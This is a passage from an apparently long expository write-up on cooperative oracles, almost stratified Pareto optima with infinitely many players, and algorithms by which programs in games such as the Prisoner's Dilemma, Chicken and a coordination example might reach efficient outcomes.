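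Every outcome of this game that starts with c = 1 is an ordinary Pareto optimum, since starting earlier would reduce the original first player's utility by at least half. But no SPO exists, because earlier players have absolute priority over later ones and there is always an earlier player.

When a game has no equilibrium, game theorists sometimes settle for an approximate one, in which no player can gain more than some small ε by switching strategies. Rachmilevitch (2013), in *Symmetry, equilibria, and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players*, constructed a game that has no Nash equilibrium but has an approximate one for every ε above 0. Allowing small gains wouldn't help here, because at every jointly fair outcome, infinitely many players get 0 and have a stratified improvement that would give them 1, the largest gain possible.

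### Limits with infinitely many players

The remedy in *Cooperative Oracles* uses pointwise limits. A sequence of outcomes converges pointwise if each player's strategy converges on its own. The strategies may converge at different speeds, so there may be no outcome in the sequence where all of them are close to their limits. For example, suppose that in the nth outcome player n outputs 1 for certain and everyone else outputs 0. Each player outputs 1 at most once in the sequence, so the pointwise limit has everyone at 0, even though every outcome in the sequence has a player who outputs 1.

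The closure of a set consists of the set and all its limits. For instance, the closure of the set of numbers greater than 0 and at most 1 also includes 0. A set is closed if it already contains all its limits.

The set of all outcomes is compact even with infinitely many players. When the players can be numbered, this means that every sequence of outcomes has a subsequence that converges to an outcome. We can find one by first choosing a subsequence in which player 1's strategies converge, then choosing a subsequence of that one in which player 2's also converge, and so on through the list. The first outcome from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on form a subsequence in which every player's strategies converge. Tychonoff's theorem, from the 1930s, proves compactness for any number of players.

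Compactness would fail if all players had to be close to their limits at the same time. For example, if the nth outcome has player n output 1 and everyone else output 0, any two outcomes differ by 1 for some player, so no subsequence would converge. Compactness also fails for probability distributions over the whole numbers. A distribution that puts all its weight on n has no limit as n grows, since every number ends up with weight 0. For this reason, a proposed oracle for correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through shared randomness, has a valid proof only for finitely many players with finitely many moves.

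The existence proof relies on a consequence of compactness. If every finite group of sets from a collection of closed sets has an outcome in common, then the whole collection does. The sets must be closed. For example, the intervals 0 < x ≤ 1, 0 < x ≤ ½, 0 < x ≤ ⅓ and so on are not closed. Every finite group of them overlaps, but no number lies in all of them. Including 0 in each interval makes it closed, and 0 then lies in all of them.

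Utilities must also be continuous with respect to pointwise limits. A player's utility may depend on infinitely many others, but all except finitely many of them must together have only a slight effect on it. As Rachmilevitch recounts, Bezalel Peleg proved in 1969 that a Nash equilibrium exists for any number of players if their utilities are continuous in a suitable sense and each has finitely many actions. Peleg also gave a counterexample with discontinuous utilities, in which each player chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 1 raises a player's utility by 1 if only finitely many players choose it, and lowers it by 1 otherwise. When the players randomise independently, the probability that infinitely many of them choose 1 is either 0 or 1. If that probability is 0, everyone prefers to choose 1, and if it is 1, everyone prefers to choose 0, so there is no equilibrium.

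*Finitistic approximations* notes that researchers studying games with countably many players have mainly asked whether Nash equilibria exist. The problem in the integer game is instead that no jointly fair outcome is stratified Pareto optimal for everyone. The game has continuous utilities and an obvious Nash equilibrium in which everyone outputs 1, but that outcome isn't jointly fair.

### Almost stratified Pareto optima

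An outcome is almost stratified Pareto optimal for player i if it lies in the closure of the set of outcomes in the jointly fair set F that are SPO for player i. It is an almost stratified Pareto optimum (ASPO) if this is true for every player. The set of ASPOs is therefore the intersection of the players' separate closures.

In the integer game, the outcome with everyone at 0 is an ASPO. To show this for player 0, let the nth outcome in a sequence start at player −n with probability 1:

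| n | r₋₃ | r₋₂ | r₋₁ | r₀ | r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 1/512 | 1/1024 | 1/2048 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every outcome in the sequence is SPO for player 0, because player −1's probability is above 0 and player 0 must output half of it. Each player's probability shrinks to 0 along the sequence, so the sequence converges pointwise to the all-zero outcome. The same sequence works for every other player once it reaches outcomes that start before that player.

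The all-zero outcome is also the only ASPO. In any other jointly fair outcome, some player k is the first whose probability is above 0, so player k−1 is at 0. In every outcome that is SPO for player k−1, that player's probability is above 0 and player k's is half of it. Player k's probability is still half of player k−1's in any limit of such outcomes, so player k can't be above 0 when player k−1 is at 0.

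### Why an ASPO always exists

The proof first deals with finite groups of players and then uses compactness to extend the result to everyone.

1. Take any finite group of players and hold everyone else's strategies constant. By Kakutani's theorem, some outcome is fair for the whole group. Any finite number of fair sets therefore overlap. The fair sets are closed, so by compactness all of them overlap, which makes F nonempty. F is also compact. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions, which Fallenstein and colleagues used for reflective oracles, would also show directly that F is nonempty.
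2. Take a finite group again and list its members so that if one depends on another, but not the other way round, the player depended on comes first. Maximise their utilities over F one after another in this order, as in the proof for the original bargaining procedure, and let r be an outcome that remains at the end.
3. Suppose F contained a stratified improvement on r for some member i. Earlier members on whom i depends would lose nothing. Any other earlier member doesn't depend on i, so its utility would stay the same. All the earlier maxima would therefore still hold while i's utility rose, but r already gives i the most that those maxima allow. So r is SPO for every member of the group.
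4. For each player, take the closure of the set of outcomes that are SPO for that player. By step 3, any finite number of these closures overlap. By compactness, all of them have an outcome in common, and that outcome is an ASPO.

The order in step 2 matters. For players 2 and 5 in the integer game, maximising player 2's utility first gives an outcome that starts at player 2 with probability 1. Player 5 gets ⅛ and can't improve on that while player 4's strategy stays the same. If player 5's utility were maximised first, the outcome would start at player 5, and player 2 could still gain 1.

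### Can closing an empty set make it nonempty?

A commenter on the 2018 continuation of the series argued that ASPOs achieve nothing. Every SPO is also an ASPO, so the new concept doesn't narrow the choice. And if there are no SPOs, there are no ASPOs either, because the closure of an empty set is empty.

This would be right if we first found the outcomes that are SPO for everyone and then took the closure. In the integer game, there are no such outcomes, and the closure of the empty set is empty. If we instead start with each player's own set of SPO outcomes, which is nonempty, taking its closure adds the all-zero outcome. The closures therefore have an outcome in common, just as the intervals overlap only after each has gained its endpoint.

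The objection is easy to raise because the continuation defines an ASPO for a set of players as a limit of outcomes that are SPO for all of them. This definition fails in the way the commenter described when it is applied to everyone at once. The accompanying proof avoids the problem by taking the closure for each finite group and then intersecting these closures. This gives a slightly stronger result, since for any finite group the chosen outcome is a limit of outcomes that are SPO for all its members at once.

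### Is the all-zero outcome good enough?

The all-zero outcome gives every player its lowest possible utility. If player 0 output 1 instead, later players could output ½, ¼ and so on, and nobody would be worse off. "Almost" describes how close an outcome is to others that can't be improved for a given player, and doesn't limit how much that player could gain.

*Cooperative Oracles* defends the concept on the grounds that agents have limited access to each other. Because their utilities and responses are continuous or nearly so, an outcome should count as a failure only if an improvement can be identified continuously. An outcome fails to be ASPO for player i only if player i could also improve on every jointly fair outcome close enough to it. At the all-zero outcome, player i can fairly output 1 only because player i−1 is at exactly 0. If player i−1 output 1 with probability one in a billion,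 player i would have to output 1 with half that probability and could do no better. A reflective oracle can't confirm that a probability is exactly 0, so player i can't tell which situation it is in.

This explains why an individual player can't reliably find the improvement. It defends the bargaining procedure less well, because the procedure selects the whole outcome and could select one that starts at player 0. But player −1 would then have the same complaint that player 0 had, and so would every player before it. If we removed everyone before player −n, the game would have exactly one SPO, the nth outcome in the table above. The all-zero outcome is the limit of these solutions as n grows. No jointly fair outcome makes every player better off than the all-zero outcome, since each one leaves infinitely many players at 0.

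Games with infinitely many players can also end badly when the players agree completely. Voorneveld's *The possibility of impossible stairways* shows that players with identical payoffs can all follow dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do, and still get the lowest possible payoff. This can't happen if the payoff function is continuous, unless it is constant. Switching players to their dominant strategies one at a time never lowers the shared payoff, and continuity ensures that the payoff is no lower in the limit, when everyone has switched. Continuity doesn't prevent bad outcomes in the integer game, because each improvement there harms the players who come later.

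### When ordinary SPOs are enough

An SPO exists even with infinitely many players if every chain of strict dependence ends, so the weaker concept isn't needed in that case. A player strictly depends on another if it depends on that player but that player doesn't depend on it. When every chain ends, each group can settle after the groups it depends on. For example, if the integer game had only players 1, 2, 3 and so on, its only SPO would have player 1 output 1, player 2 output ½, player 3 output ¼, and so on.

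A single group may also be infinite. If its members can be numbered and have utilities between 0 and 1, their utilities can be added with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. An outcome that maximises this total is Pareto optimal for the group, because any Pareto improvement would raise the total.

Using ASPOs where SPOs exist can allow unnecessary waste, even with two players. Suppose player A can output 1 with any probability a and doesn't care about the outcome. Player B wants its own probability, b, to be as high as possible, but it considers any b fair if a = 0 and only b = a/2 fair otherwise. The outcome (0, 0) isn't an SPO, since B could output 1 while A stayed at 0. But it is an ASPO, because A has nothing to gain from any change, and for B it is the limit of outcomes such as (0.1, 0.05) and (0.01, 0.005), where B can't do better unless A changes its strategy.

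## Can one oracle select efficient outcomes in every game?

Every program can consult the same reflective oracle. If the oracle reports that two matching players will cooperate fully, they do. The same oracle also determines the outcome of the stag hunt between two other programs, and of every other game that programs might play, so choosing an oracle means choosing a fixed point for all of these games at once. The first post of *Cooperative Oracles* announced an oracle that would select efficient outcomes for them, and the 2018 continuation of the series states two theorems about it.

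### A player as two programs

The continuation treats each player as a pair of programs: a strategy program that outputs the player's action, and a utility program that outputs 0 or 1. The player's utility is the probability that the utility program outputs 1. Both programs may flip coins and consult the oracle.

Utilities must therefore lie between 0 and 1. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, U1 = 2q − p runs from −1 to 2, so we can rescale it to (2q − p + 1)/3. Player 1's utility program draws an action for each player, using the oracle's predictions, and then outputs 1 with the following probability:

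| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 1 | 1/3 |

To draw player 2's action, the program picks a random number r between 0 and 1 and queries the oracle on whether player 2 cooperates with probability above r. The answer is yes with probability q, player 2's probability of cooperating. A matching player can use the same method as its strategy and cooperate if the answer is yes.

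Games with more than two actions need a richer oracle. In the continuation, strategy programs output strings of bits, and each question to the oracle is whether a player's output begins with a certain string with probability above p. The question names a player, not just a strategy program, because players with different utility programs can share the same strategy program. A commenter found this pairing odd, since game theorists usually fix the utilities and then compare strategies. The author replied that the definition gives neither program priority, and that one can still ask what happens when a player replaces one of them.

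A strategy program may run forever. If it outputs 0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may report any probability from 0 to 0.4 that it outputs 1. In the version by Wyeth and colleagues, the reported probabilities must add up to 1, so the oracle must assign the missing 0.4 to some output. But the utility program must stop with probability 1 whatever oracle it uses. A finite number of the oracle's answers then determine utility to within any given margin of error, so utility is continuous.

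### Weak and strong cooperative oracles

A player depends on everyone its two programs may query the oracle about, directly or through a chain of other players. A stratified Pareto improvement for player i is now a change from one reflective oracle to another. It must still benefit player i without harming anyone player i depends on.

The original definition fixed the strategies of players who don't depend on player i, whereas this one fixes their utilities. The result is the same if every pair of programs counts as a player. Suppose player k doesn't depend on player i. Some other players have utility programs that only query the oracle about player k. These players don't depend on player i either, and fixing all their utilities also fixes player k's output probabilities.

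The first theorem has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal (ASPO) for every player, meaning that for each player it is a limit of oracles that are stratified Pareto optimal (SPO) for that player. The continuation calls such an oracle a weak cooperative oracle. Its proof sketch follows the earlier existence proof for ASPOs, with the set of reflective oracles in place of the jointly fair set. For any finite set of players, it goes through the groups in order of dependence and keeps only the oracles that are Pareto optimal for each group in turn. The remaining oracles are SPO for every player in the set. An oracle is an infinite list of probabilities, one for each question, and the set of these lists is compact, so the earlier compactness argument extends the result from finite sets of players to all players.

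A weak cooperative oracle can select an inefficient outcome even in a small game. In the earlier example, player A doesn't care about the outcome and player B wants a high probability for itself. Both could end up at 0, even though B could output 1 while A stayed at 0.

The strong form rules this out by guaranteeing an oracle that is ASPO for every player and also SPO for every player in a well-founded group. A group is well-founded if it has finitely many players, who ask only about each other and players in other well-founded groups. Chains of questions from such a group therefore lead eventually to groups whose players ask only about each other. To prove the strong form, the author first finds a set of oracles that are SPO for all players in well-founded groups, then applies the previous argument to that set. Players A and B each form a well-founded group, so a strong cooperative oracle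 must have B output 1 if A outputs 0. In the game with one player for every integer, no group is well-founded, and the oracle reports 0 for everyone.

The argument shows that cooperative oracles exist but gives no method for finding one. Wyeth and colleagues describe an ordinary reflective oracle that a program can approximate. The continuation has no comparable result for cooperative oracles.

### From an outcome back to an oracle

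The first theorem is about infinite lists of probabilities, while a game theorist usually wants to know which actions players will take in a particular game. A reflective oracle always leads players who finish to a fixed point of their strategies. The continuation's second theorem covers the other direction, from a fixed point to an oracle that produces it. It applies to games that meet these conditions:

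- The game has finitely many players, and each has finitely many possible outputs.
- The players can ask the oracle about each other but nobody else.
- Every player's strategy program stops with probability 1 when it can ask about the others.
- Each player's strategy is a continuous function of everyone's output probabilities.

For every fixed point of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. So if a fixed point is Pareto optimal among the game's fixed points, some strong cooperative oracle produces it.

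These conditions let us choose which fixed point the players reach. We set the oracle's answers about the players to match the fixed point we want. Their programs query the oracle only about these players, so these answers determine what they do. Because the strategies are continuous functions of the reported probabilities, each player does what the oracle reports. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that if we fix an oracle's answers to some questions, we can choose answers to all the others that are correct given the fixed ones. The fixed answers are correct too, so the whole oracle is reflective.

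The corollary does not determine which efficient outcome is selected. If a game has two efficient fixed points that favour different players, both have strong cooperative oracles.

The author left out the full proofs of both theorems because they were long, and offered to post them if readers were interested.

### Two questions about one coin

The author was unsure whether the second theorem needs continuous strategies. Best replies, for instance, are not continuous. In Matching Pennies, player 1 should show heads if player 2 shows heads with probability above ½, and tails if the probability is below ½. At exactly ½, every mixture is a best reply. To satisfy the theorem, player 1 would have to switch from tails to heads very quickly but continuously around ½.

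Fallenstein and colleagues didn't need this condition to show that every Nash equilibrium has a matching oracle. Each of their players asks the oracle one question about a program of its own and follows the answer. If a player mixes its actions at the equilibrium, the answer may be random, so we can set its odds to match that player's mixed strategy. Since each player asks a different question, we can set the odds for each one independently.

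For programs in general, it is hard to interpret Kakutani's condition that the permitted responses form a convex set, because something has to determine which permitted response a program actually gives. The program could run forever, with the oracle filling in its output. But then a player in Matching Pennies who faces a coin-flipper would have to run forever, and could show heads half the time only in the sense that the oracle reports this. The author considered this unrealistic.

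The program may instead always finish, with the oracle's random answers determining the response. This works for a player who asks whether the coin-flipper shows heads with probability above ½ and copies the answer. The probability is exactly ½, so the oracle may answer yes with any probability a from 0 to 1, and the player can play any mixture.

It fails for a player with three moves who asks this question up to twice. If the first answer is no, the player makes move 3. If it is yes, the player asks again, then makes move 1 after another yes and move 2 after a no. A reflective oracle's answers are independent even when a program repeats a question, so the probabilities of the three moves are

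a², a(1 − a) and 1 − a.

These don't form a convex set, as the average of two possible responses shows:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of these two | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| a = √0.625 ≈ 0.791 | 0.625 | 0.166 | 0.209 |
| a = 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

No oracle produces the average, because no single probability of answering yes gives all three moves the right probabilities. To match the average's probability of move 1, the oracle must answer yes with probability √0.625, which makes the probabilities of moves 2 and 3 wrong. To match the probability of move 3, it must answer yes with probability 0.75, which makes the probabilities of moves 1 and 2 wrong.

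When players share a question, treating their responses as separate can create fixed points that no reflective oracle produces, even if each player's own responses are convex. Suppose two players both ask whether the coin-flipper shows heads with probability above ½, and each shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Each can show heads with any probability, but that probability must be the same for both because the oracle answers them with the same probability of yes. If we treat their responses as separate, there is a fixed point where one player always shows heads and the other always shows tails, which no reflective oracle can produce.

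These examples show that the theorem can't drop continuity while relying on Kakutani's condition, unless someone finds another interpretation of the convex set. They don't rule out the possibility that a condition weaker than continuity would work.

### The matching player's results

The continuation tries a few strategies with cooperative oracles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it uses the matching player. In the table, x is the matching player's probability of cooperating, and the utilities are the original ones from the running game.

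| How the opponent cooperates | Fixed points | Matching player's utility | Opponent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability x | every p = q | 1, at (1, 1) | 1 |
| With probability max(x − ε, 0) | only (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| By choosing its best reply | only (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always | only (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The oracle has a choice only in the first row, where it selects full cooperation. In the second row, the opponent tries to cooperate slightly less than the matching player. If ε is 0.01 and the matching player cooperates with probability 0.5, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.49, so the matching player must drop to 0.49 too, and so on until both always defect. Both players' utilities therefore fall from 1 to 0 as soon as ε rises above 0, even though the opponent's program has hardly changed.

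The author thought this looked suboptimal but argued that tolerating even mild exploitation would encourage more of it. Suppose the player instead cooperates with a probability 0.05 higher than its opponent's, up to 1. An opponent with ε = 0.04 then leads to p = 1 and q = 0.96, which gives the tolerant player 0.92 and the opponent 1.04. Every opponent would have a reason to use an ε just below 0.05.

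Total collapse is still a harsh response to a small shortfall. Yudkowsky's principle requires only that the opponent lose something by asking for more. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld said it was unclear how much a program should punish an opponent who defects 5% more often, and that the answer probably depends on the game.

The last row of the table shows the opposite weakness. The matching player gets 1 against an opponent who always cooperates, but could get 2 by defecting. The continuation counts this as a failure. It also considers an opponent who cooperates with a probability 0.1 higher than the player's own. Against this opponent, the matching player ends up always cooperating and gets 1. If the player instead cooperated 90% of the time, the opponent would still always cooperate, and the player would get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1.

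### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the continuation's version, a driver who swerves gets 2 whatever the other does. A driver who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. If player 1 swerves with probability s and player 2 with probability t, player 1's utility is

2s + 3(1 − s)t.

If the other player swerves with probability t, going straight has an expected payoff of 3t and swerving has an expected payoff of 2, so a player is indifferent when t = 2/3. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player therefore swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2. In the two other equilibria, one player swerves and the other goes straight.

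If both players swerve with the same probability s, each gets 5s − 3s², which is highest at s = 5/6, at 25/12 (about 2.08). The continuation's strategy copies the opponent's probability of swerving if it is at most 5/6, and otherwise always goes straight.

Two copies of this player have a fixed point at every s = t from 0 to 5/6. Both do better as s rises, so a cooperative oracle picks 5/6. The second theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the rule jumps at 5/6. It does cover a version that falls very steeply from 5/6 instead, and that version leads to the same outcome.

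| Opponent | Player's chance of swerving | Opponent's chance of swerving | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 5/6 | 5/6 | 2.08, 2.08 |
| Chooses its best reply | 0 | 1 | 3, 2 |
| Always swerves | 0 | 1 | 3, 2 |
| Always goes straight | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

There are other fixed points against a best-responder, including one where both swerve with probability 2/3. The best-responder gets 2 at all of them, while the player gets 3 only if it goes straight and the best-responder swerves, so that outcome is the only Pareto optimum among them.

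The last row protects the player from opponents who commit to going straight, for example by throwing away the steering wheel. Such an opponent gets 0, but could get 2 by always swerving, or 25/12 by copying the player's strategy. This threat to crash works only if opponents know about it when they choose their programs. If an opponent has already submitted a program that always goes straight, the player crashes.

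### A movie or a board game

In another of the continuation's examples, player A wants to see a movie, while player B wants to stay home and play a board game. Both also want to be together, but either would get some value from seeing the movie alone. Suppose A gets 3 and B gets 2 if both see the movie, and A gets 2 and B gets 3 if both play the board game. If they separate, whoever sees the movie gets 1 and whoever stays home gets 0.

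Each player does what the other is more likely to do, with a quick but continuous switch around a probability of ½. This leaves three fixed points: both go to the movie, both stay at home, or each goes to the movie half the time. In the last case they miss each other half the time, and each averages only 1.5. An ordinary reflective oracle may lead to any of the three, but a cooperative oracle must lead to one of the first two.

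The players coordinate because they use the same oracle. If each consulted a different cooperative oracle, A's oracle might report that B was going to the movie while B's oracle reported that A was staying at home. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point, and their convergence results assume that the players share it. Sharing an oracle removes much of the difficulty of coordination, since players in ordinary games have no such source of matching predictions.

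The oracle can't give each player its favourite half the time, though. It would have to send both players to the movie on some occasions and keep both at home on others, but its random answers to different questions are independent.

### Drawing the oracle at random

*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* proposes sharing randomness by drawing a whole oracle from a probability distribution and having all programs use it. Each program queries the oracle for the option with the highest expected value. Any answer that can occur must be correct under the distribution conditioned on the oracle giving that answer.

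In the movie example, half of the oracles could answer "movie" to both players and half could answer "home" to both. A player who gets the answer "movie" then knows that the other is going too, so the answer is correct. Each player averages 2.5. In Chicken, half the oracles could tell player 1 to swerve and player 2 to go straight, and the other half the reverse. Each player's action is then the best response to the other's. This also gives each player an average of 2.5, compared with 25/12 for two copies of the earlier strategy.

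The set of valid distributions is convex, unlike the set of reflective oracles. If we mix two valid distributions, the situation in which an oracle gives a certain answer is a mixture of the corresponding situations in each. For the questions the oracle is asked, an answer that is correct in both situations is also correct in any mixture of them. The problem of the player who asks twice disappears as well, because an oracle, once drawn, always gives the same answer to the same question. That player would make move 1 or move 3 but never move 2, and every mixture of moves 1 and 3 would be possible.

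This version covers only a finite set of programs that provably finish, and a program's question may not depend on the distribution of its own answer, since that would allow liar paradoxes. When the agents choose their best actions, the valid distributions correspond to correlated equilibria, in which no agent gains by departing from the action assigned to it by a shared random signal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is best whatever the signal is, so these agents still defect.

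### Adding and dropping questions

*Cooperative Oracles* calls its definition of dependence "clunky" because it is based on which queries a program makes, even if the answers make no difference. A commenter on the continuation pointed out that players could exploit this by changing their queries without changing how they play.

A player can add any utility function to the optimisation by asking about a player who has that utility function and a trivial strategy. For example, one of the prisoners could ask the oracle about the jailer described earlier and ignore the answer. That prisoner now depends on the jailer, who already depends on both prisoners, so all three form one group. Every outcome with p = q is then an SPO again, including mutual defection. Both prisoners lose the guarantee of cooperation, even though only one asked about the jailer.

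A player can also stop depending on another player by running that player's program instead of asking the oracle about it, and passing the program's questions on to the oracle. Suppose player A in the movie example runs B's strategy program many times and goes wherever that program chooses most often. B's program asks only about A, so A's strategy program now asks only about A. If A's utility program does the same, A no longer depends on B, but B still depends on A.

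The three fixed points are the same as before, but A now forms a group of its own and has priority over B. The only SPO is the one A likes best, in which both go to the movie. Rewriting its program in this way lets A choose between the two efficient outcomes. B could do the same, but if both did, each program would run the other and neither would finish.

The author agreed that the trick works and took it as a reason for programs not to ask about more players than necessary, but also gave an example of its limits. Suppose each of three players asks about the other two. Player 1 can run player 2's program, which asks about players 1 and 3. Player 1 still has a question about player 3, and running player 3's program would raise a new question about player 2. Replacing every question this way would never end. Player 1 also still depends on player 2 indirectly, because player 3 asks about player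 2. According to the author, the definition counts the questions that strategy programs ask because several players who ask about each other generally can't replace all of their questions with computation.

*Cooperative Oracles* suggests checking whether the function a program computes varies with another program's output. This would stop the prisoner from bringing in the jailer with a question whose answer it ignores, but the prisoner could still do so by letting the answer change its probability of cooperating by 10⁻¹⁰. It's also unclear whether this would restore B's position, since A's program would still contain a copy of B's and consult the oracle only about A.

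### Which program should a player submit?

A cooperative oracle selects among fixed points, but the players' programs determine which fixed points exist. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit programs that choose best replies, mutual defection is the only fixed point, so every reflective oracle leads to it. The continuation therefore splits the design of cooperative agents into choosing an oracle, which its theorems address, and choosing a strategy program, which remains an open problem.

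The author hoped for a program that would act roughly as functional decision theory recommends. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting its decision procedure's output everywhere the procedure runs, including in other agents' predictions. Best-responding agents don't do this, because they treat the other player's action as fixed even when it depends on a prediction of what they will do.

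The strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the movie example are each tailored to one game. In Chicken, for instance, someone had to work out that 5/6 was the right threshold. By contrast, "choose the action with the highest expected utility" is a rule that works in any game, and it leads to Nash equilibria. The continuation looks for an equally general rule that resists exploitation and gives opponents a reason to aim for a Pareto optimum. It also looks for a criterion for when to exploit opponents who allow it, such as those who always cooperate.

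The rule for refusing unfair offers in the ultimatum game is one starting point, because under it opponents lose by asking for too much. The author expected such increasing retaliation to be part of the answer, but the rule requires a fair outcome to be specified first. The Nash bargaining solution is a candidate for that outcome, though the author knew of no algorithm that would arrive at it naturally.

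## Can the agents find an efficient outcome by themselves?

Three proposals give the agents an algorithm they can run, unlike the bargaining procedure in *Cooperative Oracles* or a cooperative oracle. In the first, the agents rule out outcomes in rounds. In the second, they build up predictions of each other from scratch, and in the third, they learn by playing repeatedly.

### Ruling out outcomes in rounds

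*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for any finite game. The post extends a version for two players with two moves each that had already circulated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The procedure starts by cutting each player's range of strategies into small pieces. A cell combines one piece from each player and includes its edges. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, where U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q, cutting each player's probability of cooperation at ½ gives four cells. In the table, L means a probability of at most ½ and H means at least ½, with player 1's letter first.

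| Cell | Centre (p, q) | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | (¼, ¼) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HL | (¾, ¼) | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| LH | (¼, ¾) | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| HH | (¾, ¾) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each player ranks the cells by its own utility at their centres. If a player is indifferent between two cells and one is a Pareto improvement on the other, the player ranks that one higher. A player rules out a cell by adopting a strategy whose fair set misses the cell entirely. Each round then has three steps:

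1. A lottery shares out the cells that players have already ruled out.
2. Each player adopts a new strategy, given by a Kakutani map, that rules out all the cells assigned to it.
3. The new strategy may also rule out some of the remaining cells, but the player must start from the bottom of its ranking and not skip any.

If a player can't comply, or nobody can rule out another cell, the lottery draws again. The procedure ends when one cell is left. The players can't rule out every cell, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some outcome is jointly fair, and that outcome lies in one of the cells.

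In the first round, player 1 can rule out HL, its least favourite cell, by accepting only p ≤ 0.9q, which keeps p below ½ whenever q is at most ½. Player 2 can rule out LH by accepting only q ≤ 0.9p. Player 1 can't also rule out LL, because it would then have no acceptable response when player 2 mostly defects. If the players stopped here, the only jointly fair outcome would be (0, 0).

In the second round, the lottery can share out HL and LH in four ways:

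| Player assigned HL | Player assigned LH | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | player 1 has no acceptable response to q = ½, so draw again |
| 2 | 2 | player 2 has no acceptable response to p = ½, so draw again |
| 1 | 2 | neither player can rule out LL, so draw again |
| 2 | 1 | either player can rule out LL, which leaves HH |

In the successful draw, each player rules out the cell that the other objected to. Player 2 can keep the outcome out of HL by cooperating with probability 0.1 + 0.9p. Player 1 then no longer has to rule out HL, so it can rule out both LH and LL by cooperating with probability ¾ whatever player 2 does. The result is (0.75, 0.775), which is in HH.

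*Distributed Cooperation* argues that taking over another player's cells doesn't really impose on that player, because nobody could have played those cells if the procedure had stopped there. But the player who rules out LL ends up cooperating more than half the time against any opponent. That is safe only if the other player has adopted the strategy it was supposed to, so the procedure assumes that the players can simulate each other's strategies.

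### Why the last cell is efficient

If another cell were a Pareto improvement on the last one, every player would rank it higher, either because it gives that player more or because of the rule for ties. The first player to rule out the better cell would have had to rule out everything they ranked below it, including the last cell. Since the last cell survived, no such improvement exists.

It is harder to show that the procedure never gets stuck. The proof shows that whenever at least two cells remain, some draw of the lottery lets a player rule out another:

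1. Number the players and choose one remaining cell as a backup. Assign each ruled-out cell to the highest-numbered player whose piece of it differs from that player's piece of the backup.
2. Let each player leave its strategy unchanged except in or near its assigned cells, where it moves towards the centre of its own piece of the backup. Inside an assigned cell the player always moves, so it accepts no outcome there. The response changes continuously, so this is a Kakutani map.
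3. Find the last player's least favourite remaining cell. If another remaining cell has a different piece for that player, use it as the backup. The last player can then rule out its least favourite cell in the same way as its assigned cells.
4. If all the remaining cells have the same piece for the last player, try the player before, and so on. Two different cells must differ in somebody's piece, so some player can always rule one out.

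With HH as the backup, this gives the successful draw in the table. But a successful draw could take a very long time to come up. On a 10 × 10 grid with two cells left, there are 2⁹⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁹) ways to divide the other 98 between two players, and the proof shows only that at least one of them works. The players could use the assignment from the proof instead of a lottery, but they would first have to agree on a backup cell.

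That choice can decide who benefits. In the earlier example, where player A prefers a movie and player B a board game, a 2 × 2 grid soon leaves two cells, one where both probably go to the movie and one where both probably stay home. If the lottery has each player keep ruling out the cell it objected to, A can rule out staying home. If it has the players swap, B can rule out the movie. Both results are efficient.

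### What the centres can hide

A commenter on *Distributed Cooperation* found a flaw in using a cell's centre to represent the whole cell. If the cells are small enough, the utilities at the centre are within a small δ of those elsewhere in the cell, but a Pareto optimum among the centres can still be far from efficient in the real game.

In the commenter's example, δ is 0.001 and three players get (2, 2, 3) at the centre of one cell and (100, 100, 2.9999999) at the centre of another. Player 3 gets slightly less at the second centre, so the second isn't a Pareto improvement on the first, and the first cell may be the one that survives. But the game has an outcome worth (100, 100, 3) very close to the second centre, which would give players 1 and 2 fifty times as much without giving player 3 any less. Smaller cells don't guarantee a better result, since a loss of any size to one player is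 enough to block the improvement. The example of the spectator with 10⁻¹⁰ units to give away relied on the same weakness of Pareto optimality.

The author accepted the objection and proposed a weaker target, which is an outcome that no alternative improves by more than δ for every player at once. This condition is robust to small errors in the utilities, and the author planned to prove that small enough cells would satisfy it. But it still allows the bad result in the example. If player 3 can't get more than 3, no alternative to (2, 2, 3) benefits every player by more than δ.

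The weaker target has the advantage of not needing the rule for ties, which the same commenter thought was especially unlikely to follow from a more general decision theory. The rule makes a player consider others' preferences when two outcomes give it the same utility. On the 2 × 2 grid for the movie example, A gets 1.5 both at the centre where the two probably stay home and at the centre where A probably goes to the movie alone. A has to rank the first higher because B prefers it. The author conceded that the rule is compatible with self-interest but not motivated by it.

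Without the rule, the procedure guarantees only that no other cell is better for everybody. This can fall short of Pareto optimality when a player gets the same utility from different outcomes. If the possible payoffs to two players fill a square, only the top right corner is Pareto optimal, but no outcome along the top or right edge can be improved for both players.

### Starting from an empty prediction

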